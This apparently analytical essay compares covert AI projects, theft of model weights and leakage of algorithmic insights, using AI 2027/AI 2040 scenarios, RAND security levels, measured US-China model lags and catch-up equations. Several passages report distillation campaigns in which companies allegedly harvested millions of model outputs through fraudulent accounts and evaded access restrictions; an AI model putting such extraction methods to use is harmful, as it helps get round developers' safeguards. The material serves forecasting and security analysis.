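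One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. It implies that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, four years after the date the plan sets for legal developers. One reader found this baffling because, without the deal, racing developers would have needed only about another year to reach superintelligence, and the covert project can read nearly everything the legal developers discover.

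One author answered that the project has far too few chips. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research. The covert project has half a million H100s, or 1/200 of the computing power of the legal research effort. That is still large by past standards, and could in principle repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in less than six hours.

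A simple calculation shows how much depends on the pace of published research. It assumes that the covert project never gets more chips, does no research of its own, and has to make up the 200-fold shortage with leaked algorithms. The table uses rough guesses from AI 2040 for how much algorithmic progress would leak under three policies. Under the filtered policy, researchers can come and go but reports are redacted. Under the strict policy, researchers live at the datacentre and can't communicate with anyone outside.

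| Policy | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Time to make up the shortage if efficiency triples each year | Time if algorithms improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything leaks | 100 percent | 4.8 years | 10 years |
| Nearly all research published | 67 percent | 7 years | 14 years |
| Filtered reports | 47 percent | 10 years | 21 years |
| Strict secrecy | 14 percent | 34 years | 69 years |

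Publishing all frontier research has less of a downside than it might seem, because so much already leaks in the filtered version. Only strict secrecy makes a large difference, and according to AI 2040 it would be extremely hard to achieve.

The number of secretly diverted chips matters less than the pace of algorithmic progress. If research is published and algorithmic progress is slowed, going from the lowest to the highest number of chips in AI 2040's range shortens the wait from 17 years to 10. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress shortens it from 14 years to 7. This explains why AI 2040 focuses so heavily on slowing that progress.

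The 14-year figure is close to the 13 years between the start of the deal and 2043, but the match is partly coincidence. The calculation leaves out the covert project's own research, and the project would have to go beyond the level legal developers reached in 2030 to match top human experts. Its chips might also wear out too soon. One reader thought most would break after about five years of use. If so, a project that couldn't replace them would fail in nearly every case in the table.

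The start date also matters. One author considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding. In the scenario, it begins a year before that. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), a follow-up post to *Plan A*, acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

### An idea that needs few chips

The table assumes that algorithms improve gradually. A single discovery that cut the compute needed for small-scale training by a factor of 200 would immediately remove the covert project's disadvantage, and chip controls might no longer stop much smaller groups.

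One critic thinks such a discovery is likely if researchers remain free to communicate. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to emerge from work on small models and thinks tens of thousands of groups might then be able to build superintelligence. The critic would make it a crime to spread advanced research, as the United States has done with military radar. Another reader worries that people could use published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous.

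The plan's defenders reply that it already slows algorithmic research and allows governments to ban dangerous lines of work. One reader added that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This is only modest reassurance, because the figure describes improvements to current methods, and Byrnes expects something different to replace them. AI 2040 concedes that a new paradigm would go straight to any covert projects and that nobody could undo the leak.

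Secrecy might not save the deal either. The critic wanted China and the United States to place officials in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm. A commenter asked what would stop either government from running it in secret. The critic answered that the outcome would probably still be disastrous, but keeping the algorithm from everyone else would at least gain some time. Secrecy therefore does more to stop small groups than to stop the two governments most able to build a covert project.

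One author said he was open to tougher restrictions if there were political support, but thought that limiting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. That would be a real drawback for a plan that relies on outsiders to find mistakes in safety claims.

### What happens to the American lead

Publication would also help legal competitors. The reader who was baffled by the covert project asked whether the United States would have lost its lead by the end of the pause. One author replied that it wouldn't, because by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would make everyone very confident that no covert project existed. The reader still couldn't see how American companies would stay ahead of legal rivals, and objected that if the deal collapsed, dozens of developers around the world might be able to build superintelligence, compared with perhaps one or two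 American companies now.

Elsewhere, AI 2040 accepts that rivals would catch up and counts this as a benefit. It argues that many companies in many countries should have similarly powerful AI, because a small group that controlled all the best systems might be able to establish a dictatorship. Spreading capabilities this widely would make it less likely that anyone, including the United States, gains a decisive strategic advantage.

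The leading developer would still keep some of its lead. If 67 percent of algorithmic progress leaks, a developer whose efficiency triples each year pulls ahead of a rival that relies only on the developer's published work by a factor of about 1.4 a year, or about 6 over five years. A country that kept more chips under the deal would have a further advantage, though chips that its rival could bomb are less useful in a crisis.

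### Davidson's "dry tinder"

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports Davidson's criticism that, while the deal lasts, the world keeps building chips that developers are not allowed to use to automate AI research. He compares this computing power to "dry tinder" because developers could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down. If the number of chips had grown tenfold by then, they could run ten times as many copies of any given AI researcher. Publication would add to the problem, since many developers would start with nearly the same algorithms and have good reason to fear falling behind.

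The post suggests a version of the plan that limits chips more and algorithms less, which would also be easier to enforce. This would leave less compute to fuel rapid AI progress if the plan collapsed, but faster published progress would help covert projects. In the table, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress halves the time the covert project needs. The best balance depends on whether open collapse or secret cheating is more likely.

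Another commenter would go further and destroy chip factories and their equipment. He estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to repair a broken deal. One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about hidden chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 would bring little advantage in a world full of legal chips, but might bring a large one if almost nobody else had any.

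The same commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper too vague for anyone to reproduce its new dataset. By the time American regulators have raised the matter with their Indian counterparts, several other companies have copied the technique. Public access to code and training records would prevent some of this, since outsiders wouldn't have to rely on the company's paper. It would help less with datasets, because some of them stay private under the plan.

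### Whether governments would agree

AI 2040 predicts opposition from leading AI companies, whose main advantage over competitors is often their algorithms, and from much of the US government, which would be giving information to a rival. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, would welcome complete research transparency but doubts it is achievable.

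## Stolen weights compared with continuing leakage

Without an agreement like the one in AI 2040, a leading developer would try to keep both its model weights and its algorithmic insights from rivals. If a rival steals the weights, its capabilities jump once, whereas if insights leak, its capabilities improve faster for as long as the leaks continue. Forecasters disagree about which matters more, partly because they have different stages of takeoff in mind.

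### Separate security levels for weights and secrets

In AI 2027's security forecast, Dean grades the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately, using the five attacker levels from RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights. The levels range from amateurs with up to $1,000 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people.

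A developer reaches a given security level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of preventing that level of attacker from copying its best model within two months. It reaches a security level for secrets if it has the same chance of preventing the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes of secrets from the past month. The weights test covers a single theft of at least 2 terabytes, while the secrets test covers how much leaks each month.

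Dean's estimates for OpenBrain are:

| Date | Weights level | Secrets level | Staff with access to recent secrets | Of these, staff leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

OpenBrain's secrets are never better protected than its weights. Dean first assumes that 0.5 percent of the staff with access are leaking, which he considers roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. The share rises to 1 percent in 2026. OpenBrain can then cut access sharply because AI does more of the research.

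It is hard to remove every spy from a project. Ten workshop participants estimated a 51 percent chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if it had chosen its staff to avoid this. They estimated a 32 percent chance for a similar Chinese project.

The dates for reaching level 5, the highest security level, look optimistic. At an earlier workshop, only 6 of 27 participants thought the government could bring an entire frontier project to level 5 in under six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion. Dean allows about a year to bring weights to that level. His table has OpenBrain's secrets at level 5 in December 2027, but his text says this would take until 2028. If the text is right, the secrets stay exposed to the most capable states for nearly all of the scenario's takeoff.

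The theft also gives DeepCent a reason to protect its own ideas. While it is six months behind, it has little reason to hide them, because they are unlikely to help OpenBrain. Once it has nearly caught up, it isolates and monitors its researchers, and by August 2027 its secrets are better protected than OpenBrain's. A theft can therefore reduce the flow of ideas back to the leader.

Dean doesn't convert leaked kilobytes into months of progress for DeepCent, so the forecast can't settle whether weights or secrets matter more.

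### The case for guarding secrets first

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that developers need to protect algorithmic secrets from states years before they need to protect weights to the same standard. GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without the methods behind them. But developers were already working on the methods for much more capable systems, and they can't take back a method once it leaks.

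He expected algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, and thought American secrets could easily be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power by the time developers built human-level AI. That advantage equals two to four years of algorithmic progress at the rate he expected. The estimate is probably too high if Chinese researchers would discover many of the same methods themselves.

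Aschenbrenner also thought developers could keep such secrets, because only dozens of people at a company might need to know the key details of a particular breakthrough. He pointed out that quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour. But this example shows only that companies can resist ordinary commercial espionage. He thought protection against a determined state would require government help.

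He made one important exception to his order of priorities. The scenario that worried him most was China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. Even if China had been far behind, it could use the model to start its own intelligence explosion, and "any lead the US had would vanish". That claim is too strong if China is short of chips, but the exception shows that his ranking depends on what the stolen model can do.

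Once AI makes research ten times faster, a commenter on another AI safety plan would want the opposite order from Aschenbrenner, with state-proof security for weights first and for algorithmic secrets soon afterwards. The two views are compatible because Aschenbrenner was mostly writing about the years before AI could do research.

He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese developers did build strong reasoning models in that period, but this doesn't show that they stole the methods, because they could have relied on public clues, independent discovery or distillation.

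### Why RAND started with weights

RAND studied weights partly because a thief can use them without repeating the training. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

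RAND's other reason for starting with weights was that they are easier to protect. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, and many employees need to know it, but few need to read the full weights. This reason is sensible, but it isn't evidence that losing the weights would do more harm.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback in RAND's later report on insights. A rival that obtained the technique before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained afterward. A thief without the chips or staff to use such a method might still sell it to someone who had them.

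They think a company that considered its weights a likelier target than its insights could reasonably protect the weights to level 4 and the insights only to level 2. Protecting insights better than weights would be harder, because stolen weights also reveal some insights. Following Aschenbrenner's advice to guard secrets first would therefore still mean protecting some weights early.

Secrecy also slows research. At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have researchers work only at approved sites, limit their travel, and possibly live on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures would be effective and costly, but disagreed about whether they were worthwhile for a given company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate how much a stolen insight would help a rival.

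### Distillation as a third channel

Distillation copies abilities from a finished model, like theft, but a rival can repeat it each time the leader releases a better model, so it can also continue like leakage.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the account is accurate, copying can start very soon after a release, although MiniMax still had to train its own model afterwards.

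Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, about 640,000 a day, according to a letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI made similar allegations against Moonshot in September, as reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

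The NSA, CISA and FBI consider distillation central to how some China-based companies develop AI, and state in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that it significantly shortens those companies' development times.

How much it shortens them is unclear. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, cautions that the totals are developers' unverified allegations. It adds that benchmark scores can't show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese companies' own engineering. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, concludes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities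 or remove the need for advanced chips.

Developers can restrict leakage, but one developer's defences may only shift it to another developer's models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from it by 90 to 99 percent. Anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot then relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has publicly verified this, and Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. If the report is right, the leak rate depends on the least protected of several similar models.

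A reviewer of a draft of AI 2027 thinks its security forecast overlooks one kind of distillation. A rival could transfer what a model gained from reinforcement learning into its own, different model without copying the whole weights file. The reviewer expects this to make a moderate difference. It could matter much more if most of a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning, but AI 2027 seems to assume very large models that learn mainly from their initial training.

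The reviewer guessed that China would have stolen the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's reinforcement learning, and probably the full weights of one of the two models. Still, the reviewer found a single theft plausible, because takeoff in the scenario leaves time for only a few operations that each take months.

Distillation through public access is also limited because a leader can use its best models privately before releasing them. If research is ten times faster than normal and the leader waits three months before each release, it makes two and a half years of ordinary progress during each wait. If ordinary progress is a threefold gain per year, a rival that copied each release perfectly and instantly would still be about 16 times behind (3^2.5).

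### One theft against a year of leaks

The logarithmic gap-closing rule from growth economics can compare theft and leakage directly. If T is the leader's software efficiency and A is the follower's, the rule is:

yearly change in ln(T/A) = (g − n) − c × ln(T/A)

Suppose the leader's research is ten times as fast as a pace that triples efficiency every year, so g is about 11. The follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's, so n is about 5.5. At the start, both have the same chips, and the leader's software is 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. Leakage closes the logarithm of the gap at a rate, c, of 1 a year, so an insight takes a year to leak on average. A theft on the first day removes the initial gap.

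| What the follower gets | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and leakage | 3.4 times | 8.7 times | 32 times |
| Leakage alone | 5.2 times | 12 times | 39 times |
| Theft alone | 3.9 times | 16 times | 243 times |
| Neither | 6.8 times | 27 times | 421 times |

For almost five months, theft alone leaves the follower with a smaller gap than leakage alone. After that, leakage helps the follower more, and by the end of the year the gap is six times as wide with theft alone as with leakage alone.

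The theft also helps the follower less if ideas are leaking. It makes the final gap 1.7 times smaller without leakage but only 1.2 times smaller with leakage, because the follower would have learned many of the stolen model's methods during the year anyway.

These figures probably overstate how much of the initial gap a theft would close, because someone who steals a model doesn't get all of the leader's latest methods. They also exclude any help the stolen model could give with research, which would make theft more useful than they suggest.

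The example also provides a test of Aschenbrenner's claim that secrecy is worth a 10 percent slowdown. If the leader stopped every leak but did research 10 percent more slowly, the gap after a year without a theft would be 140-fold, compared with 39-fold at full speed with leaks. Secrecy would widen the gap unless it slowed the leader by more than about 22 percent. However, a 10 percent slowdown would leave the leader's efficiency at a third of what it would otherwise have been, a loss equal to a year of ordinary progress.

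### If the theft comes later

A later theft removes a larger gap and leaves less time for a new one to open. If the follower steals the leader's model after six months, the gap at the end of the year is 16-fold without leakage and 8.7-fold with it. Any theft after about the fourth month that brings the follower level with the leader leaves a smaller gap at the end of the year than leakage alone does.

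That comparison makes late thefts look better than they are, because it considers only one date. A follower that gets no leaks and waits six months to steal the weights is behind by a factor of 27 just before the theft. If the leader could do something irreversible with such an advantage, the theft would come too late. Waiting is also risky because the leader may improve its security. In Dean's forecast, the security of OpenBrain's weights rises from level 3 in April 2027 to level 5 in December.

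The stolen model must also arrive quickly to be useful. Suppose copying starts in the third month and finishes in the sixth. By then the stolen model is 16 times behind the leader. A follower that had relied on leaks would be only 12 times behind, so the stolen model would be worse than the follower's own.

Repeated thefts, by contrast, would limit how far a follower falls behind. A follower that instantly copied the leader's current level every four months would never be more than about six times behind, even if nothing else leaked. In AI 2027, OpenBrain develops three main models before its strongest security is in place, so stealing two or three of them would start to resemble continuing leakage.

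### If the stolen model does research

A stolen model that does research also speeds up the follower's progress, but this boost shrinks relative to the leader's as the leader builds better models. In Dean's forecast, DeepCent's progress multiplier is 80 percent of OpenBrain's in April 2027 and 20 percent in December.

If the model stolen on the first day raised the follower's own research from 50 to 80 percent of the leader's pace for the whole year, theft alone would leave a 9-fold gap instead of a 243-fold one. With leakage as well, the gap would be 4-fold. If the boost lasted only four months, the gap would be 81-fold with theft alone and 20-fold with both. For theft alone to match a year of leakage, the stolen model would have to keep the follower at about two-thirds of the leader's pace all year.

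The theft would matter even more to a follower with no AI researchers. If it still worked at the old human pace, leakage alone would leave it behind by a factor of about 630 after a year. A stolen model that raised it to half the leader's pace would reduce that factor to 243, even without leaks. This is close to Aschenbrenner's exception, though the lead shrinks instead of vanishing.

A stolen model could also help the follower understand and apply leaked insights. If it doubled the catch-up speed, c, but didn't help the follower's own research, the gap with both theft and leakage would fall from 32 times to 11 times.

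## What lags between developers have been since 2023

Outsiders can't observe the leak rate needed to compare theft with leakage, but they can observe how long after a leading model's release a rival releases one that performs about as well. Most measurements compare closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights while the leading American ones are closed, so the lag between closed and open models is similar to the lag between the two countries.

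### Measured lags

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models on mathematics, science, software and cyber tasks, and its later results are in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest cyber figure, using a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a result from a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

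| Comparison | Period or model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American, general ability | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
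| Chinese behind American, general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Open behind closed, cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Open behind closed, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open behind closed, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Open behind closed, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

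### How the counting rule changes the lag

For each day of its study period, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This rule favors open models, because two models with uncertain scores can count as equal even if one is probably better. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher raises the 2026 lag from four months to six. The average gap in that period was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The same data therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months depending on the method, so the increase from three months to four may not be meaningful.

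The length of a lag also depends on the date it is counted from. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. But on Epoch AI's index, the frontier stayed at about GPT-5's level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Counted from that release, a model that matched GPT-5 in late April 2026 was only five months behind.

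The choice of tests can make an even larger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that aren't public. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a public mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

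To combine its tests, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. A model can't rank highly just by doing well on easy tasks, but the ranking still depends on which tasks CAISI includes.

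The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI's results show a widening gap, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. CAISI's next evaluation doesn't support a steadily widening gap, because GLM-5.2 matched a model released six months earlier.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, but long tasks may be a better guide to whether a follower could automate research.

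### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6- to 12-month lead. Kimi K3 also ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. By September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

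Kimi K3 was much further behind on cyber tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser engine, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

AISI had warned that its 4- to 7-month estimate didn't show whether open models would match the jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete cyber exploits on its own. Even if both models can do this, they may not be equally good at it.

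Later reports disagree about the trend. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at a record low of about 3 percent. That doesn't convert directly into months, because a small difference near the top of a test can take a long time to close. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in November 2026, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American companies block distillation. It doesn't explain the nine-month estimate, but it reports that the best American model scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47.

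### How long a frontrunner stays in front

The top model on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and models held the top place for a median of about seven weeks. A company can lead for longer than its model does, because it may replace its own top model, as OpenAI did when o1 passed o1-mini.

Even so, the lead has moved between companies quickly. In Epoch AI's scores, Google passed OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and lost the lead to GPT-5.2 about three weeks later. Google regained first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, then lost it to GPT-5.4 Pro after two weeks. OpenAI retook the lead by 0.3 and 1.1 points, margins far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. At 14 points a year, one point is less than four weeks of progress. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus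 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Gemini 4 Argon had brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its American rivals in AI 2027, and it supports Harms's criticism. But frequent changes of leader could partly reflect release schedules. Two companies with equally advanced research would trade the lead every two months if each released a model every four months and their releases were staggered by two months.

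American companies as a group have kept their lead much longer. Up to late 2025, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the index never fell below four months. This record gives little reason to expect one company to stay ahead, but more reason to expect a country to.

### Why catching up takes less computing power

Catch-up efficiency is the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to train a model that matches an existing one. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates it at 16- to 60-fold. Most estimates of algorithmic progress are around threefold a year.

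Epoch AI's training estimates show how such large figures can arise. Kimi K2.5 was released in January 2026, less than seven months after xAI's Grok 4. It scores slightly higher than Grok 4 and used about 1/86 as much computing power. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference.

Much of that difference probably doesn't come from new algorithms. The first developer to reach a level has to find out what works, and may spend far more on training than it needs to. A follower knows that the level is possible, may know which methods succeeded, and can train on the outputs of better models and target the benchmarks used to evaluate its own. A comparison that picks the most efficient follower each time will also show faster progress than one that tracks a typical developer.

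To advance the frontier, a developer needs methods that still help at the largest scale, where no one has yet shown what works. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that better methods mattered much more below the frontier than at it.

Catch-up efficiency is the more relevant figure for a follower's lag. Suppose a follower's training budget stays at a fifth of what the leader used for its current model. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the follower needs about 18 months to reach that model's level. If it improves 16-fold, the follower needs seven months, and if it improves 60-fold, less than five. The last two results are close to the measured lags, but they don't independently confirm them, because both kinds of estimate compare similar sets of models.

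A model of the leader's own progress shouldn't use these rates. A leader can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Did the lag stay constant when progress sped up?

Epoch AI finds that growth in the top score on its index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. This change is the closest thing to a real test of whether followers trail by a fixed length of time. A constant lag of seven months would have widened the gap in scores from about 4 points to about 8, while a constant gap of 8 points would have shortened the lag from about 13 months to seven.

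Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4, reaching its level in May 2024. In a rough comparison using Epoch AI's tables, counting scores within one point as equal, a Chinese model matched OpenAI's o1 within about five months, o3 within seven and a half, and GPT-5 within eight. The lag therefore fell by roughly half when progress nearly doubled, as the catch-up equations predict if copying speeds up along with research.

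The history of open models looks similar. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. The first capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though a model can be capable without matching OpenAI's.

This is very weak evidence against a fixed lag. The long lag before the acceleration comes from a single model, GPT-4. Z.ai had been releasing large language models since 2021, but DeepSeek and Moonshot had released none when GPT-4 came out. Baichuan-7B, released in June 2023, scores 90 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Chinese companies would probably have caught up faster with later models even if American progress hadn't accelerated, because they had gained staff, money and experience.

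The top score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, so there has been no second acceleration to test. The three later lags show no sign of shrinking further. On cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of the lag fell during a period of rapid progress, but Barry's later estimate of six to seven months is no shorter and uses different tests.

Benchmark scores may also mean different things in different years. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the same coding tasks as leading closed models. If that is right, the practical lag has shrunk by more than the scores indicate. A gap that stays constant in index points also may not stay constant in effective compute.

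The acceleration was less than twofold and affected the whole field, whereas takeoff forecasts involve a tenfold or hundredfold acceleration that starts inside one company. A follower that kept up with the earlier acceleration might still fall far behind during the forecast one.

### AI 2027's six months

AI 2027 puts DeepCent six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 gives the same lag for June 2026, and most other measurements are within two or three months of that figure. Six months was a good forecast of how far public Chinese models would trail public American ones.

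But the scenario's lag is between the projects themselves, including their unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers don't always release their best models. If a leader keeps each model private for three months and the follower releases its own immediately, a public lag of six months means a true lag of nine. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which is another reason to think its figures understate the gap.

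The measurements also don't show how quickly ideas leak, because a lag of about seven months could come entirely from a shortage of chips or entirely from ideas leaking slowly. Distillation could shorten the lag in either case.

No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that China stole the weights of a frontier American model, as it does in AI 2027. RAND counted one or two earlier cases in which a leading model leaked. The accusations that US agencies made in September 2026 concern distillation, according to The Korea Times. A secret theft is still possible, since participants in Dean's workshop thought the US government had only about an even chance of learning of one within a month. AI 2027 also dates its theft to February 2027, so it is too early to count the lack of a confirmed theft against the scenario.

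## How far the predicted lead depends on the leakage assumption

Several rules for how ideas leak are compatible with a lag of about six months, like the one Chinese developers have had recently. But these rules imply very different leads once AI speeds up research. The comparison below shows the differences using illustrative numbers, which are not estimates for any real developer.

### Three rules fitted to the same lag

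Suppose two developers have the same chips. The leader's software efficiency, T, triples every year, so its growth rate, g, is 1.10 (ln 3). The follower's own research raises its efficiency at half that rate, so n is 0.55. The follower's efficiency, A, is six months behind the leader's, so the gap, T/A, is 1.73 (3^0.5).

The gap stays at 1.73 only if leaked ideas make up the difference between the two growth rates, which is 0.55. Each of the three catch-up curves from growth economics can do this with the right catch-up speed, c:

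- **Exponential:** c × (1.73 − 1) = 0.55, so c is 0.75.
- **Logarithmic:** c × ln 1.73 = 0.55, so c is 1.
- **Logistic:** c × (1 − 1/1.73) = 0.55, so c is 1.30.

Now suppose both developers' own research becomes ten times faster on the same day. Leaks must then make up a difference of 5.5 a year to keep the gap steady. If c doesn't change, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Condition for a steady gap | Steady gap | Steady time lag |
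|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.75 × (T/A − 1) = 5.5 | 8.3 times | 10 weeks |
| Logarithmic | 1 × ln(T/A) = 5.5 | 243 times | 6 months |
| Logistic | 1.30 × (1 − A/T) = 5.5, which is impossible | None, because the gap grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The time lag is the logarithm of the gap, divided by the leader's new growth rate of 11 a year. For the exponential rule, that is 2.1 / 11, or 0.19 years.

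If leakage also becomes ten times faster, c rises tenfold in every rule. The gap then stays at 1.73 in all three cases, and the lag falls to 18 days. If c only triples, the steady gap still falls from 243 to 6.2 under the logarithmic rule and from 8.3 to 3.4 under the exponential one. Under the logistic rule, the gap grows without limit unless leakage becomes at least 4.2 times faster.

### A short takeoff may end first

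A gap takes time to reach its steady value. The table follows the same example, with c unchanged, through the first year after research speeds up.

| Rule | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6 times | 7.1 times | 8.3 times |
| Logarithmic | 5.2 times | 12 times | 39 times |
| Logistic | 5.5 times | 16 times | 135 times |

After three months, the choice of rule hardly matters. The gap is about fivefold and the lag is seven or eight weeks under every rule, because the rules differ mainly in what happens to a follower when the gap is large, and a large gap has not had time to open. Under the logarithmic rule, the gap is still only about half its steady value after two years.

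The later figures also require a lot of progress, since at ten times the ordinary pace the leader's software would become 59,000 times as efficient in a year. But AI 2027 guesses that only five to ten halvings of training cost remain, which is a total improvement of between 32 and about 1,000 times. With ten halvings left, the leader would reach the limit in less than eight months, with a gap of about 8, 18 or 28 times, depending on the rule. With five left, it would get there in under four months, with a gap of between 5 and 7 times.

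So a real takeoff might not last long enough to show the 243-fold gap or the endless divergence that the equations predict. Both matter most if algorithms can improve much further than AI 2027 guessed.

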